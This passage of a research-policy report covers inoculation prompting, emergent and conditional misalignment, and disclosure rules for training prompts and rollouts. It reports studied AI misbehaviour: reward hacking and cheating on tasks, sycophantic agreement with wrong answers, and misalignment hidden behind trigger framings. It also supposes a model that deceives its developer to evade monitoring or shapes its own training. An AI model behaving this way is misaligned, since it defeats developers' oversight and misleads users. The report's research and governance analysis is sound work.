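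*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides further evidence that inoculation prompts have a real effect. In three models with 6.9 billion weights, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. The paper also reports that such prompts worked better than placebos, and that some protection remained when the prompt was present during testing. If the misaligned behaviour simply depended on the prompt, it should have returned when the prompt did.

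Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, the benefit comes mainly from a genuine effect rather than from dependence on the prompt, but they could not determine how much each contributes. Most of their results rest on a single training run per condition. The evidence supports using irrelevant prompts as controls more clearly than it supports any general estimate of the size of the genuine effect.

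The genuine effect may depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the better an inoculation prompt prevented misalignment, the more strongly it triggered misalignment later, with a nearly perfect correlation. Such a prompt may keep a behaviour out of b by storing it in c.

### Does training explore motives as well as actions?

In March 2026, some researchers argued that reinforcement learning explores different motives as well as different actions. They use "motives" to mean internal features that describe the character a model is playing and stay fairly stable across situations, without implying that the model has feelings.

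Their argument starts from the fact that the same action can have many motives. In a simulated negotiation, a model could get the same deal through honest cooperation, flattery or quiet pressure. Even identical answers can come from a model that means well or one that only pretends to. The reward doesn't depend on the motive, so training may strengthen whichever motive happened to produce the successful rollouts. A developer could therefore try to influence which motives the model samples, for example by changing the system prompt.

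On this argument, changing a model's motives is better than blocking high-scoring actions, because a model that can earn more by breaking a rule is under pressure to find ways around it. Changing its motives need not reduce the reward it can earn, so this pressure should be weaker. Developers also have commercial reasons to help models discover better actions, but fewer reasons to examine the motives behind those actions.

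Inoculation prompting is among the main evidence for this view, because explaining the same cheating differently can change how a model behaves elsewhere. There is also evidence that training on correct answers can increase reward hacking if the reasoning behind them considers cheating. Proponents admit that this evidence is only suggestive. None of the experiments separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions, since a prompt that changes one usually changes the other. A better test would train two models on the same answers to the same tasks and change only the motive, but researchers would first need a reliable way to measure motives.

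Later results weaken some of the evidence. Proponents noted that models trained to write insecure code for a security class showed almost no emergent misalignment, apparently because the innocent purpose protected them. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing. The requests in this dataset varied in wording and stated purpose, but the classroom framing still triggered misalignment. GPT-4o models showed almost none of this effect.

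Jose and Stastny's results are a further difficulty. Synthetic documents gave their model an innocent reason to cheat, and the model endorsed that reason, but it became more misaligned than models without the documents. Either the model's statements about cheating did not reflect its motives during training, or an innocent motive was not enough to prevent misalignment.

Some methods steer a model's motives by acting on its internal features during training. Critics also object that strong training pressure could lead the model to express the same motive in a form that the method does not detect. They would rather make sure that the tasks do not reward cheating. Another concern is that a capable model might limit its own exploration and so influence what it learns.

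### Why do good habits spread less?

The goblin behaviour spread unintentionally, but developers often struggle to make the behaviour they want spread. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues had earlier found that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

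These findings conflict less than they seem to. By the standard that Lindsey applies to character training, the habit of mentioning goblins also generalised poorly, since two-thirds of the mentions came from 2.5% of the responses. People noticed the rest because even a few mentions of goblins stand out in answers on unrelated subjects such as tax. A small general rise in honesty would be much harder to notice, and would disappoint a developer who wanted honesty everywhere.

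The behaviours also differ in what they require. A model can add a goblin to almost any explanation by choosing one unusual word. To be honest, it has to recognise what honesty requires in each situation, whether it is reporting a failed test, reviewing a business plan or writing an email for someone else. Published examples are also a biased sample, because developers investigate bad habits that spread to other prompts and good ones that don't, but few would write a report about a bad habit that stayed with its original prompt.

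### What would predict spread across many prompts?

Behaviour should spread more easily to new prompts if training rewards it under many prompts. In the two-part model, half of what a language model learns under one prompt carries over to a new one. With 13 prompts, the number of templates PrAg-PO used for two of its models, the share is 13/14, or about 93%. This is useful if the behaviour is good mathematical reasoning, but a way of cheating that works under all 13 templates would spread just as well. Riché and Warncke's rephrasings did bring back unwanted behaviour along with wanted behaviour.

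A difference in rewards between prompts should have the opposite effect. If one prompt rewards a habit and another, equally common, penalises it equally strongly, the two updates to b cancel and the model learns to make the habit depend on the prompt. OpenAI describes no such penalty offsetting the Nerdy reward. Even a penalty under other prompts would have worked slowly at first, while goblins were still rare in those rollouts.

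Experiments with mixed data support the view that contrasting examples help tie a behaviour to its context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes had taught the model when not to misbehave, which also made the problem harder to find.

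In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) deliberately used contrast between prompts. They trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning to check simple sums, using a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user's wrong answers. Each prompt included a label for how easily the evaluator could be swayed, and the training labels covered only fairly suggestible evaluators. When tested with a label for a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels.

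With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was 47.6%. The extra text alone therefore made no difference, and the model used the labels only when they carried information about the reward. But the method was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs failed to produce the effect. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on politically slanted articles. Labels that named the slant raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8% when the test prompt asked for an unbiased answer, which was still below the 82.0% it scored before training.

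What a model already associates with a behaviour also affects how far it spreads. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment by Chloe Li's team in which two models learned identical preferences for certain cheeses. One was first trained on documents linking these preferences to American values, and it later favoured pro-American policies. The other, first trained on documents linking them to affordability, later preferred accessible art and fashion. The team did not test whether such effects survive reinforcement learning.

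The number of system prompts used in training is therefore a poor predictor of how far a behaviour will spread. Training that rewards the same habit under a hundred system prompts provides no contrast, while training that rewards opposite habits under two prompts does. Riché and Warncke note that the markers around a system prompt stay the same when its content changes, so a model can tie a behaviour to the presence of any system prompt. Tests with new system prompts would miss this, but a test without one could reveal it.

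Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. To predict whether a trait will spread from one system prompt to others, researchers would need these measurements for each prompt separately, including prompts the model never saw in training. They could then check, before the trait reaches the next model's training data, whether reward under one prompt makes it more common under the others.

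## What should be recorded and disclosed about training prompts and sampled answers?

To find the cause of a model's habit, an investigator needs to know which prompts were used in training, how the model answered, and which answers received higher rewards. Developers can record all of this during training, but current law requires them to publish very little of it. The EU requires a general description of training data. US state laws on the largest models mostly concern risk assessments, although from 2028 Illinois will give auditors access to internal material.

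### What determines the rollouts

A full record would cover everything that affects which answers the model samples and which of those answers training reinforces. The contents of the table are inferred from the experiments in earlier sections, not taken from a published standard.

| Record | What an investigator could not work out without it |
|---|---|
| Questions, and how often each appeared | Whether the model practised on harmful requests, or kept training on questions it could already solve |
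| Exact system prompts and templates, with their proportions | Which instructions accompanied a rewarded behaviour, and how often |
| The prompt used for each update, if it differs from the sampling prompt | Whether the model learned to act on a hint or to manage without it |
| Temperature, group size, and which model wrote each rollout | How likely a rare answer was to appear in a group |
| Every version of the reward model or checking program | Why one rollout gained probability and another lost it |
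| Filters on questions and groups | Whether the model never cheated, or a filter removed the groups in which it did |
| Rollouts reused as later training data | How a habit passed from one model to the next |

The exact wording of prompts matters because small changes can alter what a model learns, as with "behave as if" and "respond as if" in the inoculation experiments. The proportion of each prompt matters too. If one system prompt rewards a habit and another penalises it equally strongly, their effects on the model's general behaviour cancel only if the two prompts are equally common. With a 90 to 10 split, the net push towards the habit is 80% of what the first prompt alone would give. Readers can't tell an even split from an uneven one if the prompts are listed without their shares.

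Storing every rollout from a small run takes little disk space. Olmo 3's training used 64 groups of eight, or 512 rollouts per step. At 10,000 tokens per rollout and about four bytes of text per token, 1,000 steps would produce about 20 gigabytes. A run at a leading company could be thousands of times larger, and an agent's rollouts also include the files and web pages it reads. Such a company could store a random sample instead. If one rollout in 1,000 contains a particular cheat, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one example.

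Saving only the random seeds would be less reliable than saving the sampled answers, because small rounding differences between computers can change one token and therefore the rest of the answer.

### The EU's public summary

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover "all stages of the model training, from pre-training to post-training", which includes reinforcement learning.

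The template has an entry for whether the developer trained on users' prompts, but no separate entry for prompts that staff write. These would probably belong under "other sources of data", which covers anything the earlier entries leave out and includes "human generated data through reinforcement learning" as an example. The notice refers to "all sources and types of data", which suggests that prompts are covered, though a developer might object that they are not training content because GRPO teaches the model only to answer them, not to reproduce them. Even if prompts are covered, a sentence saying that staff wrote instructions for training tasks might be enough.

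Which entry covers rollouts depends on which model wrote them. The entry on synthetic data applies to training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", including the developer's own unreleased models. It would cover rollouts that a small model writes for a larger one, and probably an older model's rollouts that become SFT data for its successor. It is unclear whether it covers ordinary GRPO, in which a model learns from its own samples. If it does not, the entry for other sources might.

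The required detail is limited in either case. Developers have to name any marketed models that produced synthetic data and give some information about other models they used for this. They report the total amount of text only by choosing one of three ranges, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be in that range whether reinforcement learning added a billion tokens or a trillion. The European Commission does not require the exact mix of data, because it wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Developers therefore do not have to disclose the proportions of prompts, the sampling settings or the design of rewards.

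The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A separate EU code of practice goes further on system prompts, but companies disclose them to the AI Office, not the public. Signatories that develop the most capable models must include the system prompt in a report on each model. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that this requirement covers the prompts for all of a company's own products that use the model, since one product's prompt may contain safety instructions that another's lacks.

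The code defines a system prompt as instructions that a model receives "before a user interaction begins". Training rollouts often involve no user, so the definition fits training prompts poorly. Chan notes that the AI Office can also request further documentation, for example on how a company prevents unauthorised changes to its prompts. Asking for the training prompts would be a natural extension, but Chan does not propose it.

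### State laws in the US

California's AB 2013 comes closest to requiring a description of training prompts. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to publish a "high-level summary of the datasets" behind a generative AI system and to disclose any "cleaning, processing, or other modification" of the data, along with the purpose of those changes. Adding a template to every mathematics question could count as a modification, but the law does not mention prompts, and a developer could describe the change without publishing the template.

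The law also requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data generation. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3110* defines this as using seed data to create artificial data with "some of the statistical characteristics of the seed data". Rewordings of a mathematics question fit this definition well. A 10,000-token solution has much less in common with the one-line question that prompted it, so it is unclear whether sampled answers count. If they do, the developer only has to answer yes, because describing the purpose of the synthetic data is optional.

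California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes "reinforcement learning" in that total, as do the other two laws. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring a model under these laws, but developers do not have to describe it or publish training prompts or rollouts. They must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

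Rollouts could reach the authorities indirectly, through the duty to report critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If this happened during reinforcement learning, the developer would have to report it within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Cheating on a programming exercise alone would normally fall far below the reporting threshold.

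New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have brought it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the responsible state office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might be able to use this power to ask for records of training prompts, although the law's examples concern incidents and safety frameworks.

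Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the only one of the three laws that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028 and gives the auditor "access to all materials reasonably necessary" to check the developer's compliance with the law. Those materials could include training prompts and rollouts, but only if they are relevant to the developer's duties.

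| Law | Prompts written for training | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Probably covered, in general terms | Covered if another model wrote them, otherwise unclear |
| California AB 2013 | Unclear | Unclear |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required, except through incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required, but the state office may add duties | Same as for prompts, plus incident reports |
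| Illinois SB 315 | Not public, but auditors may see them if relevant | Same as for prompts, plus incident reports |

### Published prompts are mostly those of finished products

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies. It found that Anthropic and xAI published their products' system prompts, and it found no transparency at the other six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its website and mobile apps and logs changes to them, but the published versions have left out descriptions of the model's tools. Chan also found in March 2026 that Anthropic and xAI provided system prompts, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not.

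Some of these prompts are public for other reasons. Willison (2026), in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes the instruction in OpenAI's Codex tool not to mention goblins. He has also shown that published prompts can be incomplete. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed several lines in its system prompt that were missing from the versions it had published. The company copied its prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison recommended automating this.

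Even developers who write their own system prompts may not see the model's full input. Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, and it answered correctly. It did so again when he added a system prompt telling it to speak French. He concluded that the model was probably also receiving a hidden prompt.

The prompt of a finished product is a poor guide to the prompts used in training. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes a note about US export controls in June 2026, and explains that Claude knows about these events only from the note. Anthropic evidently wrote that passage for the finished product. Readers could tell from the Codex instruction that OpenAI wanted to suppress a habit, but OpenAI had to explain that the cause was a reward used with one personality, because readers could not have inferred this from the instruction.

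A company can disclose how it trained a model without publishing the system prompts for its products. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek no credit for system prompt disclosure, but DeepSeek's paper on R1 includes the template for R1-Zero, the sampling temperatures, the group size and the weight of the KL penalty. A researcher studying how training shaped the model's answers would learn more from these details than from the system prompt of DeepSeek's chat app.

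Companies with closed models have disclosed some facts about their training prompts. OpenAI described the Nerdy personality and its reward after the goblins became noticeable, and Anthropic has disclosed that it uses inoculation prompts to train Claude. These disclosures concern particular findings and are not regular records. The state laws on frontier models let a developer put the required information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, but a card can meet these requirements without mentioning training prompts.

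Fully open releases let outsiders investigate questions that the developers did not ask. Because Olmo 3's developers published a checkpoint from every training stage, Karouzos and colleagues could show that the model's answers lost most of their variety during SFT. Many open models are released only as final weights, which do not allow this comparison. Checkpoints do not replace records of the rollouts, however, because new answers sampled without the original prompts and settings may differ greatly from those that training reinforced.

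### Records and tests a developer could adopt

The simplest measure is a versioned record of prompts. Every change to a system prompt or template would get a number, a date and a reason, and every stored rollout would include its prompt's version number. Willison's call for automatic updates and Chan's questions about unauthorised changes concern the prompts of finished products. Extending them to training prompts is an inference, but the need is similar, since an unrecorded change could affect millions of rollouts. The record would take up almost no space. The main difficulty is getting every team to use the same system, including contractors who supply training tasks.

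A developer could also compare the model's behaviour with and without each training prompt. In the experiments on inoculation and conditional misalignment, tests under ordinary prompts missed some of the bad behaviour, so the developer should test the model with the training prompts, close variations of them, new system prompts and no system prompt.

The number of answers a developer needs to sample depends on how rare the behaviour is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 5% at the usual significance level, a developer needs about 600 answers from each model under each prompt. For 13 training templates and a condition without a template, that is about 8,400 answers per model, about as many as Olmo 3 sampled in 17 training steps. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 answers per condition, or roughly 330,000 per model. Scoring the answers could cost more than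 sampling them if the behaviour is hard to recognise, as subtle dishonesty is.

Running safety tests after every change to the prompts or sampling would help fill the gap in evidence on varied system prompts and refusals. The state laws on frontier models already require large developers to explain when they consider a model "substantially modified" and in need of a new report. A developer could count a major change to the training prompts as such a modification, though none of these laws requires it.

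To find out whether the new prompts caused a change in the model's behaviour, the developer would have to train two models that differ only in their training prompts, because testing only the final model would not show the cause. Training both is affordable with small models but may be too expensive with the largest ones. Experiments on small models can give an early warning, though their results may not carry over to larger models.

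Checking rollouts before using them to train another model could stop a habit from spreading. OpenAI's comparison of rewards for rollouts with and without creature words is a useful example, though it came only after people had noticed the habit. A routine check could look for words, formats and types of answer that have become much more common than in the previous model, then test whether one prompt or reward favours them. It should also record whether the new dataset keeps each rollout's system prompt, since removing the prompt could help a habit spread.

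Such checks work best for visible habits, such as mentioning goblins, which a program can count. It is harder for a program to detect when a polite answer also misleads the user. A filter may also remove the visible sign of a problem without fixing its cause. For example, if a reward favours overconfident answers, deleting the word "definitely" from the data will not make the model less confident.

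### Arguments against publishing everything

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their training prompts secret, since a good set of prompt templates may take months of experiments to find and a competitor could copy them in minutes. The European Commission limited its disclosure template partly to protect trade secrets, and the state laws on frontier models allow developers to redact trade secrets. AB 2013 has no trade secret exemption. Conventus Law notes that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets may count as taking its property under the US Constitution. This argument is weaker for a high-level summary than for the full text of every prompt.

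Rollouts can be even more valuable to competitors than prompts. The s1.1 models learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, so publishing a few thousand good rollouts could give away much of what a developer had paid to train. Other developers who trained models on those rollouts could also weaken those models' refusals, as happened with s1.1.

Publishing some prompts and rollouts would also help people misuse a model. Safety training can produce answers that fulfil harmful requests, and releasing them unfiltered would spread the information that the training was meant to withhold. Publishing an inoculation prompt might let people trigger the behaviour it suppressed, since restoring the prompt can bring that behaviour back. Keeping the prompt secret would not remove this weakness, but it would give the developer time to find and fix it before publication.

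These objections apply mainly to the full text of prompts and rollouts. A developer could publish the number of training prompts, their general purpose and the results of tests with and without them while revealing little that a competitor could copy. It could also state whether it uses inoculation prompts and whether it reuses rollouts in later models. This division between public and private information is an inference, and no current law makes it.

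### Confidential access for auditors

Confidential access would let outsiders check the full records without making them public. The Illinois General Assembly has written detailed audit rules that could serve as a template. A developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and even note-taking. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

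The restrictions could make rollouts harder to examine. An auditor who can't take notes might be able to check whether a policy document exists, but would struggle to find patterns in 100,000 sampled answers. The developer could let the auditor run searches and statistical tests on the developer's computers and take away only the totals. If the auditor examines a random sample, the auditor should choose it, because the developer could otherwise leave out the worst examples.

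A more serious limitation is that the Illinois audit checks compliance with the law and with the developer's own safety framework. If the framework doesn't mention training prompts, the auditor may have no clear right to see them. The records may also no longer exist by the time of the audit. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law require developers to keep information for five years only if they redacted it from documents they have to publish. Those documents don't have to include training prompts or rollouts, so a developer could delete the prompts and rollouts without breaking this rule.

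Developers could solve both problems by committing, in their safety frameworks, to keep records of training prompts and samples of rollouts and to test the model after major changes. The Illinois auditor could then check, without new legal powers, whether they had done so. New York's office might be able to add a similar duty through its rules on additional reporting, but a legislature could set a clearer minimum for every large developer. Without a common minimum, a company that promised detailed records would face a stricter audit than one that promised none.
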